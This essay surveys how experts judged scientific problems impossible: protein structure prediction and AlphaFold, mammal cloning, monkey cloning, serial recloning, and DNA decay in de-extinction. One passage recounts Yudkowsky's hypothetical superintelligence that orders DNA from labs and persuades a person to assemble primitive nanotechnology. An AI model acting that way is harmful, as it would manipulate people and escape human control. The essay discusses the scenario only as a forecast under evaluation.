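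Levinthal was not arguing that protein structures were impossible to predict. He had come to the question while trying to predict some himself. A year earlier, in *Are there pathways for protein folding?* (1968), he had described a computer system that displayed a protein on a screen and let the user push and pull parts of it while a program nudged the atoms into a nearby lower-energy arrangement. He had used it to find a plausible structure for one protein, cytochrome c. Many textbooks cite this earlier paper for his famous calculation, but, as a reader complained in a letter to The Scientist, the paper does not contain it.

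Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little it takes to remove the paradox. They compared a protein to a monkey typing a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Typing at random would take about 10^40 keystrokes, but only a few thousand if the monkey cannot change letters that are already right. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect and flips between the two, and an incorrect bond costs some extra energy U. The average time to get all N bonds right is roughly

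(1 + K)^N / (N × k₀), where K = 2 × e^(−U/kT)

Here k₀ is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong, and kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. With no penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is 3^100, which is Levinthal's number. With a penalty of just 2 kT, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator falls to about 2.5 × 10^10. At the flipping rates assumed in the paper, the protein then folds in about a second.

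They did not offer this as a theory of real folding. In the model, each bond finds its correct state independently. In a real protein, amino acids far apart on the chain end up touching, so the best position for one depends on many others. Finding the right shape may therefore be hard for a deeper reason than the number of shapes.

### The hardness proofs

Ngo and Marks (1992), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, pointed out that even if a protein has a huge number of possible shapes, there may be a way to find the right one without trying them all. A computer can easily sort a list of a hundred names, even though the list has more possible orders than a protein of a hundred amino acids has shapes in the textbook calculation. To show that folding was hard, someone had to show that there was no good shortcut.

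The standard way to do this is to prove that the problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. "Quickly" refers to how the running time grows with the size n of the problem. At n = 100 and a million steps a second, a method that needs n^5 steps finishes in under three hours, while one that needs 2^n steps takes about 4 × 10^16 years.

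*Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein* (Unger and Moult, 1993) gives a proof for a simplified protein. In this model, each amino acid fills one cell of a three-dimensional grid, and neighbours on the chain must sit in neighbouring cells. Every pair of amino acids adds to the total energy according to their types and their distance apart. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy.

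Unger and Moult proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into a protein. That problem is to place n objects in a row so that the pairs with the highest weights are close together. Unger and Moult represented each object as an amino acid and put 3n + 2 neutral amino acids between each object and the next, so that the chain was slack enough to allow any order. They then chose an energy rule that heavily penalised any object outside a single straight line. Anyone who could quickly find the lowest-energy fold of this chain could also quickly find the best order for the objects, so folding must be at least as hard as the ordering problem.

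Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of protein folding*, used electric charges on a grid. His imaginary molecule has parts he named the bedstead, the mattress and the pillows, and charged rods that fit the pillows only if a certain matching puzzle has a solution. Neither his molecule nor Unger and Moult's looks much like anything in a cell. But Berger and Leighton (1998), in *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) is NP-complete*, proved the same result for a model that biologists already used. That model has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water and those that do not, and counts only contacts between the water-avoiding ones. Unger and Moult had suspected that such simple models were hard too but could not prove it.

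These proofs are correct, but they concern the worst case. They show that, unless most computer scientists are wrong about NP-hard problems, no fast method finds the lowest-energy shape for every sequence. As Fraenkel himself pointed out, a fast method could still exist for the sequences found in living things. Natural selection may have favored proteins that fold easily, and he noted that some artificial proteins don't settle into a stable shape. He added that large proteins seem to fold in separate units of up to about 200 amino acids, so natural folding may never involve the very long chains for which the growth in running time matters most.

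We should expect this on physical grounds, because cells face the same computational limits as computers. If finding a protein's lowest-energy shape were intractable, the protein would not reach it either. It would get stuck in another shape, which would harm any organism that depended on the protein.

Unger and Moult accepted that natural proteins might be "easy" instances, but they were wrong to conclude from the proof that prediction programs "must in essence mimic the pathway mechanism used by proteins themselves". The proof rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show that a method has to copy nature's to work most of the time.

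Protein design, too, has a hardness proof, *Protein Design is NP-hard* (Pierce and Winfree, 2002). The next year David Baker's group at the University of Washington made Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. Designers can choose targets that look easy, an advantage the proof does not take into account.

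### The blind contests

Around 1990 several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did badly on new proteins. Some of the successes were probably "postdictions", in which the researchers already knew the answer. In 1994 John Moult, who had just published the hardness proof with Unger, helped to set up a fairer test called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and give competitors only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction.

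Its main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a little less than the width of an atom. The GDT is the average of the four percentages. If 50% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 95% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is 80.

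According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a score of about 20 is no better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details begin to be right as well. Andrei Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors for the 2020 contest, put the accuracy of a laboratory measurement at above 95. Moult's informal threshold was about 90.

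In the first contest, competitors had some success with proteins that had a close relative of known structure, but their predictions for the others were essentially random. After the second, in 1996, an assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Scores rose for a few years as programs got better at finding distant relatives, then barely moved between 2002 and 2016. According to Crow's *Go with the fold*, the organisers were close to giving up before the 2014 contest.

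Progress resumed because of an old idea about evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may no longer fit together unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years. Researchers can compare the same protein in many species and use these paired changes to guess which positions touch.

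For years, trying to work out which parts of a protein touch from which parts change together gave poor results. If part A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even though they may be far apart. From about 2010, new methods considered all the pairs at once and separated most of the direct links from the indirect ones. Neural networks then learned to turn the patterns of change into estimated distances. In 2018, the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to above 60. The winner was a newcomer, AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind, which made the best prediction for about a third of the proteins.

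### How AlphaFold 2 works and what it scored

DeepMind rebuilt the system for the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the target protein's, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and each entry comes to represent the pair's relative position. The network revises the table using the lined-up sequences, then uses the table to adjust how much weight it gives to different parts of the sequences, and repeats this many times. Another part of the network turns the result into positions in space, and the system feeds its answer back in for another round.

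The network learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures. Training adjusted all the network's parts together so that its final positions came closer to the measured ones. Earlier systems had predicted distances first and then, in a separate step, looked for a shape that fit them, which caused trouble when the distances contradicted one another. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) describes the training as a few weeks on 128 processor cores, a modest amount of computing even by the standards of large AI models at the time.

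AlphaFold 2 does not try shapes one by one, so the size of Levinthal's number does not affect it. It also does not imitate the path that a real chain follows, which Unger and Moult had thought a program must do.

AlphaFold2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. Its median on the hardest category of proteins was 87, 25 points above the next best predictions. It did best on 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an account by a researcher in the same field. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those proteins normally fit together with other chains, which the system did not take into account. The measured structures of the other two came from a technique often used on floppy proteins, which may have no single correct structure.

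A median score of 92.4 passes Moult's threshold for matching laboratory results but not the stricter one that Lupas and colleagues give. A better test is whether the predictions were accurate enough to use, and the assessors could check this. The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, thought the unnamed group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a membrane protein from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. The structure could not have been leaked, because nobody knew it. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the team solved it in about half an hour. Other groups predicted the overall shape correctly but got too many of the details wrong.

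Moult announced at the end of the conference that the problem of predicting the structure of single protein chains was solved.

### Who had said it was impossible

It is difficult to find an expert who called protein structure prediction impossible, though popular accounts often present AlphaFold as a triumph over such experts. Crow's article calls prediction a "seemingly impossible problem", but that is a journalist's phrase. Lupas and colleagues recall that the long standstill led some people in the field to wonder whether a solution would ever come, which falls short of claiming that it was impossible.

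Senior scientists made weaker claims, which were about timing. Moult said in 2020 that he had never thought he would see this in his lifetime. Janet Thornton, a former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in hers. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance came decades before many in the field would have predicted. All three spoke after the result was known, when admitting past pessimism carried little risk and complimented the winner.

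After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that the median score would be between 70 and 90 in about four years. He also expected, though he did not publish this, that most proteins would not pass 90 until the late 2020s. The median passed 90 in two years, sooner than he had forecast, but the next best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the whole field to be in 2022. He had judged the pace of his colleagues fairly well but missed the possibility that one team would jump ahead of them. He also admitted that he might have said, wrongly, that such accuracy was out of reach without simulating the physics.

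The hardness proofs come closest to a real impossibility claim, and AlphaFold 2 has not refuted them. AlphaFold 2 is not guaranteed to find a protein's lowest-energy shape, and it does not work on every conceivable sequence. Unger and Moult's claim that no universal algorithm can find that shape for every sequence has held so far, and Moult could declare the practical problem solved without contradicting it.

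### Folding as an argument about AI

Some people outside biology used protein folding to argue about how powerful AI could become. In early 2014, in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, the novelist Ramez Naam argued that a sudden leap to superhuman AI was very unlikely because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, and still found it hard to model molecules. He listed "some important scenarios of protein folding" among the problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, and thought that designing a mind might well be another. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) was a friendly rebuttal.

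Naam gave an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But by that rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have built a machine with an intelligence of 1, not the 2 that Naam assumed.

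His second post avoids this mistake by assuming that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. If each machine puts the same amount of time into designing the next, the series runs 2, 2.8, 3.4 and so on, and levels off at 4. This supports his conclusion that progress would slow, as long as difficulty rises that fast and the machines never get more or better hardware.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the argument depends on a series of assumptions, most of them doubtful. An AI seldom needs a perfect answer to the worst possible case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is an NP-hard problem, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 stops, and have found a route through 1.9 million places that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. The usual cases of a hard problem can also be easier than the worst ones,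 and someone who can't solve a problem may be able to change it into one they can. Gwern adds that a small advantage can have large consequences, and that a powerful AI could acquire more computers, which Naam's calculation leaves out.

A complexity theorist who comments online as lazygraduatestudent agreed only in part, saying that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory and that AI may never predict chaotic systems very accurately.

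Protein structure turned out to be a poor example for Naam, because predicting it was hard in theory, yet a neural network learned to do it well enough to be useful. Improving an AI may still get harder as fast as he supposed. DeepMind had 170,000 solved examples to learn from and a reliable way to check each answer, and people trying to design a more intelligent mind may have neither.

### Yudkowsky's forecast

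Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew the opposite lesson. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) imagined a superintelligent machine that solves protein folding, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and persuades somebody to mix the products into a primitive nanotechnology. Since AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky has often pointed out that he had publicly predicted superintelligence would solve the problem, that people asked how he could know it was solvable, and that a system far short of superintelligence then solved it.

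Yudkowsky reasoned that proteins fold in ordinary cells through ordinary physics, so whatever they do cannot require solving an intractable problem. Some readers objected that a single event can't be "NP-hard", because the term describes a whole class of problems, and natural folding might involve only easy members of a hard class. That correction is fair, and much the same as Fraenkel's caveat, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point. If natural proteins are all easy cases, then working out how they fold by machine only requires solving easy cases.

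It is harder to say what Yudkowsky predicted. In the chapter, solving the problem means being able to write DNA whose proteins will do specified jobs in a complicated chemical system. That is a design task, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of sequences it is given. When a critic pointed out that AlphaFold 2 relies on related natural sequences and is therefore weak at designing proteins from scratch, Yudkowsky agreed that it had not solved the version of the problem nanotechnology would need.

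He has also explained that in 2008 he thought natural proteins might be the hardest part, and argued only that a superintelligence could handle proteins chosen for their unusually predictable folding. He therefore had not forecast AlphaFold 2's success with natural proteins, and the system did not do most of what he had forecast.

Another objection is that evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to find sequences that fold reliably, so its success does not show that a computer could learn the link between sequence and shape. Learning that link also required half a century of laboratory measurements. This is a good reply to anyone who says AlphaFold's arrival was predictable, but it is weaker against the claim that the problem was solvable at all.

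Yudkowsky deserves credit for seeing that the large number of possible shapes was a bad reason for pessimism. But his endorsement included no date and depended on a superintelligence that did not exist, so almost nothing that happened by 2020 could have counted against it as a forecast. He has not said who doubted him in 2008, so we can't check whether they said "impossible" or only asked for his reasons.

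### What a predicted shape leaves out

Lupas and colleagues said in 2021 that DeepMind had solved protein folding for most proteins, if the task is to predict a structure from a sequence, the program has the databases to draw on, and the protein has a fixed shape. They said it had not solved the larger problem of learning everything about folding that the sequence determines.

Some proteins, and long stretches of many others, have no fixed shape until they bind to another molecule, and some never have one. No single predicted structure can be right for these. Many proteins also work by moving, for instance by closing around another molecule, and AlphaFold 2 was not built to predict how a protein's shape changes in response to its surroundings. In the 2020 contest, it also did poorly on a protein made of 52 small repeated segments that distort one another as they come together.

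AlQuraishi expected most such gaps to close. He distinguished scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, from engineering problems, where experts know what they need and only have to do the work. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned the prediction of complexes, and possibly of a protein's main alternative shapes, into engineering. DeepMind published predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins in July 2022. His optimism about complexes proved right, as AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

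The one exception AlQuraishi was sure of was Levinthal's question of how a protein chain reaches its folded shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape but provides very little information about the folding process, and AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that an answer might take five, ten or a hundred years.

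## Cloning mammals and the argument from failed experiments

Experts who said "impossible" are easy to find in cloning, unlike in protein structure prediction. Two respected embryologists used the word in *Science* in 1984, and within two years another researcher had produced lambs by nuclear transfer, the method they had ruled out. The embryologists had based their claim on their own skilled but failed attempts, not on a theorem or calculation.

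To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a technician puts the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's genes, so the new animal is nearly a genetic copy of the donor. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes the usual steps. The technician sucks out the egg's chromosomes, fuses the egg with the donor cell, and uses an electric pulse or a chemical to start development, which a sperm would normally do. The embryo then goes into a surrogate mother.

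The German embryologist Hans Spemann proposed the experiment in 1938 to find out whether cells permanently lose abilities as they specialise. In 1952 Robert Briggs and Thomas King showed that nuclei from early frog embryos could support development in new eggs, but nuclei from older embryos did worse. John Gurdon then grew adult frogs from the gut cells of tadpoles, about 1% of the time. According to *25th Anniversary of Cloning by Somatic-Cell Nuclear Transfer*, nobody grew an adult frog from an adult frog's cells.

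The failures had two possible explanations. Specialisation might be irreversible, or a transplanted nucleus might be unable to keep up with the rapid divisions of an early embryo, so that its chromosomes broke. Only irreversible specialisation would rule out every method of cloning.

### The mouse experiments

Mammal eggs are much smaller than frog eggs, and they often fell apart when researchers pierced them. James McGrath and Davor Solter, of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, avoided puncturing the egg by drawing the nucleus out inside a small bag of the egg's membrane, which they then fused with another egg.

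They first tried it on pronuclei, the separate egg and sperm nuclei in a newly fertilised egg. They swapped these between 69 fertilised eggs from mice of different coat colours. Ten mice with the donor's colour were born, a birth rate similar to that of the control embryos.

McGrath and Solter next put nuclei from older embryos into fertilised eggs whose pronuclei had been removed, to see how many would reach the blastocyst stage, when the embryo is a hollow ball of cells ready to implant in the womb. *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* (McGrath and Solter, 1984) reported that some eggs given nuclei from two-cell embryos reached this stage, but none given nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos or blastocysts did. Their later review, *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo* (McGrath and Solter, 1986), gives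 the success rates as 95% for pronuclei, 19% for two-cell nuclei and zero for eight-cell and blastocyst nuclei.

McGrath and Solter concluded that a mouse nucleus rapidly loses its ability to direct the development of a whole animal. Their work also cast doubt on a 1981 report by Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe, who said they had cloned mice from embryo cells. McGrath and Solter could not reproduce that result, and neither could others.

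The 1984 paper is famous for one sentence, which Philippidis quotes in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*: "The cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible." This claim covers every mammal and has no time limit, although the experiments covered only one species, one kind of recipient egg and embryos a few days old. The word "simple" narrows the claim, but it isn't clear by how much.

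### Lambs, then Dolly, then mice

In 1986 Steen Willadsen, a Danish embryologist working in Cambridge, produced live lambs from the nuclei of embryos with eight to sixteen cells. These lambs refuted McGrath and Solter's claim, though most popular accounts credit Dolly. McGrath and Solter's 1984 experiments had also used embryo nuclei, so refuting them required cloning a mammal from an embryo, not from an adult.

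McGrath and Solter's reply was that the egg might have done nothing to reset the nucleus, since Willadsen had shown in 1981 that a single cell from an eight-cell sheep embryo sometimes grows into a lamb without a new egg. This was a fair objection to the idea that Willadsen had reversed specialisation, but he had still made mammals by nuclear transfer.

By then McGrath and Solter were less categorical themselves. They suspected they had inserted the nuclei too late, after the egg's signals for resetting a nucleus had faded. So they put nuclei from eight- to sixteen-cell embryos into 198 eggs within three hours of starting the eggs' development. Of these, 57% never divided and 31% divided only once, but about 3% reached the eight-cell stage or beyond. They warned that they had not confirmed which nucleus those embryos contained, and acknowledged that such nuclei might succeed "in exceptional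 instances".

Ian Wilmut, of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, heard in a Dublin bar in 1987 that Willadsen had obtained calves from even older embryos, and changed the direction of his research. With Keith Campbell, an expert on how cells divide, he produced two lambs in 1995 from embryo cells grown in a dish. Dolly was born on 5 July 1996, and the team announced her the following February. Her donor cell came from the udder of a six-year-old ewe.

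*Genomic equivalence and cloning*, published by Oxford University Press, records that the team started with 434 eggs and made 277 embryos from them, and that Dolly was the only lamb. The success rate was only 0.4% per embryo, but one lamb was enough to show that cloning an adult mammal was possible.

In 1998, Teruhiko Wakayama, working in Ryuzo Yanagimachi's laboratory in Hawaii, cloned mice from the cells that surround an egg in the ovary. He used a pipette whose tiny vibrations let it pass through the membrane without tearing it. He then cloned some of the clones. McGrath and Solter's claim had now failed in the species they had studied, and with adult cells, which should have been much harder to clone.

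### What had gone wrong in 1984

McGrath and Solter's results were sound, but their experiments failed because they used fertilised eggs. Campbell, Alberio and colleagues (2005), who include one of Dolly's makers, report in their review *Cloning* that other researchers also had little success putting nuclei from older embryos into fertilised eggs, in pigs and cattle as well as in mice.

An unfertilised egg is paused partway through cell division until fertilisation, and it contains high levels of MPF, a protein complex that drives division. When a nucleus enters such an egg, its envelope breaks down and its chromosomes condense, which exposes them to the contents of the egg. In a fertilised egg, MPF levels have fallen and the envelope of an introduced nucleus stays intact. Willadsen used unfertilised eggs, as did the teams that produced Dolly and the first cloned mice.

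Fertilised recipients also worked. In 1987 researchers obtained live mice by putting nuclei from four- and eight-cell embryos into two-cell embryos. *Developmental reprogramming after chromosome transfer into mitotic mouse zygotes* (2007) reported cloned mice from fertilised eggs, the type of recipient that had failed in 1984. The researchers had paused these eggs in the middle of dividing. McGrath and Solter probably failed because the substances that reset a nucleus collect inside the pronuclei between divisions, and they had removed the pronuclei.

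The donor cell's stage in its division cycle also matters. A cell copies its DNA once before it divides, and an unfertilised egg makes a transferred nucleus copy its DNA. If the donor cell has already copied its DNA, the embryo ends up with too much. If the donor cell is partway through copying, the egg breaks the chromosomes into pieces. Campbell and Wilmut avoided both problems by starving the donor cells of nutrients, which stopped the cells before they began copying.

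Mice were also an unlucky choice. A mouse embryo shows signs of switching on its own genes late in the two-cell stage, but a sheep embryo does so only at about the sixteen-cell stage. A nucleus taken from an eight-cell mouse embryo has therefore already started using the embryo's genes, while one from an eight-cell sheep embryo has hardly begun. McGrath and Solter described this difference themselves in 1986, and it was a good reason not to generalize from mice to all mammals.

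### Monkeys

By 2003 researchers had cloned sheep, cattle, goats, pigs, cats and rabbits from body cells, but no monkeys. Calvin Simerly, Gerald Schatten and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had used hundreds of rhesus macaque eggs without producing a pregnancy. They wrote in *Science* that, with current approaches, reproductive cloning of nonhuman primates might prove unachievable.

Simerly's group attributed the failures to the spindle, the structure that pulls the two sets of chromosomes apart when a cell divides. In a monkey egg, some of the proteins that organise the spindle sit close to the egg's chromosomes, so removing the chromosomes removes those proteins too. The embryo then divides its chromosomes unevenly among its cells. When the group left the egg's own chromosomes in place, the spindles formed properly. The group thought that in other animals, enough of these proteins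 are scattered through the egg for some to remain.

Campbell and colleagues were not convinced. The test showed that one protein was missing from the spindle, but the protein might have been elsewhere in the egg and unable to reach its place. Cloned mice, cattle and sheep also have disorganised spindles at first, and some of them develop normally. Researchers in Oregon had already produced two rhesus monkeys by putting embryo nuclei into eggs without chromosomes, which was also hard to reconcile with the claim. In 2004 Simerly's own group reported that a gentler way of removing the chromosomes produced cloned monkey blastocysts, but still no births.

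In 2018 Zhen Liu and colleagues in Shanghai announced two healthy clones of a different species, the crab-eating macaque. They had treated the embryos with trichostatin A, a drug that preserves chemical marks that help genes switch on. They had also added the genetic instructions for an enzyme that removes other marks, which keep genes switched off in specialised cells. Starting from the cells of a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and the two healthy monkeys. Starting from adult cells, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, which led to 22 pregnancies but only two births, and both infants soon died. A 2024 report described a healthy rhesus clone, also from fetal cells.

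The Shanghai monkeys did not refute Simerly and colleagues, who had written about the methods of 2003 and had said "might". Unlike McGrath and Solter, they claimed no more than their evidence supported, but their claim also told readers much less. A reader in 2003 who wanted to know whether a monkey would be cloned by 2020 could learn that it would take a new method, but not how hard that method would be to find.

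The qualification was easily lost in headlines. Scientific American's *Monkey Cloning Failures Cast Doubt on Feasibility of Human Reproductive Cloning* kept some of the caution. Progress Educational Trust's *Human cloning impossible* did not, although the article quotes Schatten as hoping only that the "natural obstacle" would allow time for legislation.

### What has held

A more modest forecast has been accurate so far. In *Don't clone humans* (2001), Rudolf Jaenisch and Wilmut wrote that animal cloning was inefficient and likely to remain so "for the foreseeable future". Campbell and colleagues put the success rate at 0 to 5% of the embryos made, and in 2023 *A review of transgenic animal techniques and their applications* gave almost the same range, 0.5 to 5%.

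The success rate of cloning was still low in a 2026 experiment. Global Times' *China clones calves from 16-year-old Bull, setting new national record* (2026) describes a team that chose 50 good embryos and put them into 40 cows. Ten cows became pregnant, and six of them lost the pregnancy. Two calves had been born by the end of August and two more were on the way, so at most 8% of the transferred embryos will become calves. Only about 40% of the team's embryos develop far enough to transfer, so at most about 3% of all its embryos will become calves. The bull was very old, and cloning from younger donors may work better.

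Developmental defects have persisted as well. Many clones die in the womb, often because of a faulty placenta. Others are born too large or with immature lungs. A lung defect killed the clone of the bucardo, an extinct wild goat, minutes after birth. Most clones that survive seem normal, and so do their offspring. The usual explanation for the defects is that the egg resets the donor nucleus incompletely, so some genes are on when they should be off, or off when they should be on. McGrath and Solter therefore correctly identified specialisation as a serious obstacle but were wrong to think it absolute.

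A firmer limit may apply to cloning clones. Wakayama began a series in 2005 with one mouse, and RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute where he then worked, announced 581 clones over 25 rounds. His team concluded that the process could probably go on indefinitely, but the series later failed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Serial mice cloning cannot be sustained indefinitely* (2026) reports that the share of embryos that became live mice rose from 7% to 15.5% by generation 26, then fell to 0.6% in generation 58, when the last mice died within a day.

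Each generation had added about 70 small mutations and one or two larger rearrangements of the chromosomes, for a total of some 4,000 small mutations by the end. In a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Wakayama acknowledged that "our previous conclusion was incorrect". His team had not looked at the clones' DNA sequences in 2013.

### From "we failed" to "nobody can succeed"

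An experiment like McGrath and Solter's tests several assumptions at once: the nucleus can still direct development, the egg can reset it, the two are at compatible stages of the cell cycle, and the surgery does no harm. If the embryo dies, at least one assumption is false, but the death doesn't show which. In their control, 95% of the embryos with transplanted pronuclei developed, which showed that the surgery was not the problem. The control didn't test whether the egg could reset a nucleus, because a pronucleus from one fertilised egg is already at the same stage as another and needs no resetting. McGrath and Solter attributed the failure to the nucleus, but it would have worked in a different kind of egg.

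A small number of attempts can also mislead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. At Dolly's rate of 1 in 277, a hundred attempts will all fail about 70% of the time, and it takes about 830 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. But the number of attempts was not McGrath and Solter's main problem. Repeating the same procedure ten thousand times would probably have made them more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

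Researchers whose attempts have failed need a reason that also covers untried methods before they can claim that no attempt will succeed. In the roundworm *Parascaris*, for example, body cells discard part of their chromosomes early in development, and only the cells that will make eggs and sperm keep the full set. No choice of egg or timing could clone the worm from a body cell alone, because some of the DNA is missing. Gurdon's frog experiments had already suggested in 1962 that specialised cells in vertebrates generally keep the DNA needed for cloning, and McGrath and Solter had no evidence that mouse cells were different.

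The new claim about recloning is better supported than the earlier one was. *Genetics* (2026), the publisher's announcement on Nature Asia, presents the study as showing that repeated cloning "cannot be sustained indefinitely in mammals". Wakayama's team identified a cause and measured its buildup as births declined. When late clones mated normally, their grand-offspring had normal placentas and better fertility, as one would expect if sexual reproduction removes the accumulated damage.

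But the evidence about "mammals" again comes from mice, this time the descendants of a single mouse. Cheng, Jamal and colleagues (2026) report in *Epigenetic Drift and the Generational Limit of Serial Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* that researchers have generally managed only two or three generations of clones in cattle, goats, cats and dogs. In pigs, the main obstacle seems to be incomplete resetting rather than mutation. Wakayama's team also did not test sequencing the donor cells in each generation and cloning only from the least damaged. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that recloning by the present method eventually fails, but weaker evidence that a method that removes the mutations along the way would fail too.

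## De-extinction and the argument from lost DNA

Cloning an animal requires one of its cells with a working nucleus. Most extinct animals left no such cells, only bones, skins and a few frozen carcasses in which the DNA has broken into short pieces. Several geneticists have therefore said that de-extinction, or bringing back extinct species, is impossible. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, said it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out about 13,000 years ago, and had three living animals.

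The company and its critics largely agree on how it made these animals, but they disagree, mostly about what would count as bringing a species back.

### Three meanings of de-extinction

De-extinction can mean making an exact genetic copy of an extinct animal, editing a living relative's genes to give it chosen traits such as a mammoth's thick coat, or supplying an animal that fills the same ecological role, whatever its genes. Conservationists have done the last of these on small islands near Mauritius, where giant tortoises from Aldabra fill the role of an extinct Mauritian tortoise without being copies of it. A perfect copy of a mammoth living in a zoo, by contrast, would fill no ecological role.

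Turner, Keyte and two colleagues, all affiliated with Colossal, treat these meanings as points on a continuum in *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* (2025). At one end is an organism indistinguishable from the original in genome, traits and ecological role. At the other is a stand-in that only restores a lost function. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main world list of threatened species, adopted the looser meaning in 2016. As Novak (2018) explains in *De-Extinction*, the IUCN's guidelines define de-extinction as making functional substitutes that are not "faithful replicas".

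Scientists who say de-extinction is "impossible" usually mean that an exact copy is impossible. In Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *Why ‘De-Extinction’ Is Impossible (But Could Work Anyway)*, the biologist Beth Shapiro said that "the biggest misconception about de-extinction is that it's possible". She is now chief science officer of Colossal. She may not have changed her mind about any fact, because in 2022 she seems to have been talking about exact copies, and Colossal's wolves are edited relatives of the extinct species. Ben Novak's job was to recreate the passenger pigeon, but he told the same magazine that nobody can ever bring back an extinct species and was planning a substitute instead.

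### How long DNA lasts

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as letters. In a living cell, enzymes repair breaks in the chain. After death the repairs stop, and microbes and water gradually cut the chain into pieces.

Morten Allentoft, Michael Bunce and colleagues measured how fast DNA breaks down in 158 leg bones of moa, extinct giant birds from New Zealand. The bones were 600 to 8,000 years old and came from three neighbouring sites with a temperature of about 13°C. The number of surviving copies of one stretch of DNA, 242 letters long, halved about every 521 years.

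People often misread this figure. Scientific American explained it as the time in which half of all the bonds between letters break, but it is the time in which half of the 242-letter stretches break somewhere. A single break is enough to spoil a stretch, so long stretches disappear much faster than short ones. If a fraction k of the bonds breaks each year, the share of stretches of L letters that are still whole after t years is roughly

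e^(−k × L × t)

and their half-life is 0.693 / (k × L). The moa bones gave a k of about 5.5 × 10^−6. With L at 242, that makes 521 years. For a piece of 30 letters the half-life is about 4,200 years, and for a single bond it is about 126,000 years.

At that rate, about 12% of 30-letter pieces would survive for 13,000 years, but only about three in a hundred million of the 242-letter ones. Scientists can therefore still read dire wolf DNA, but only in short fragments. The rate also varies a good deal. Age explained only about 39% of the differences in DNA preservation among the moa bones, and DNA in the cell nucleus decayed at least twice as fast as the DNA the team had counted. Cold slows decay, and the team calculated that at −5°C a 30-letter piece would have a half-life of 158,000 years, so frozen bones might hold readable DNA for more than a million years. In 2021, other researchers reported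 DNA that old from Siberian mammoth teeth.

The same calculation rules out dinosaurs, leaving aside their living descendants, the birds. The last of them died 66 million years ago. Even in ground that had stayed at −5°C ever since, that is about 418 half-lives for a 30-letter piece, and the surviving share would be

(1/2)^418 ≈ 10^−126

No skeleton contains anywhere near 10^126 molecules, so we should expect no pieces of DNA to survive. Real dinosaur fossils have spent most of that time in warmer ground. DNA would have to decay hundreds of times more slowly than it did in the moa bones for a skeleton to keep even a few 30-letter pieces of its roughly billion-letter genome.

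In 1994 researchers reported a 174-letter piece of DNA from a bone about 80 million years old, but specialists now attribute it to modern contamination. A member of the moa team expressed regret in *Moa bones reveal DNA half-life but Jurassic Park remains fiction*, published in The Conversation, that the results would disappoint people who wanted to hear about dinosaur DNA.

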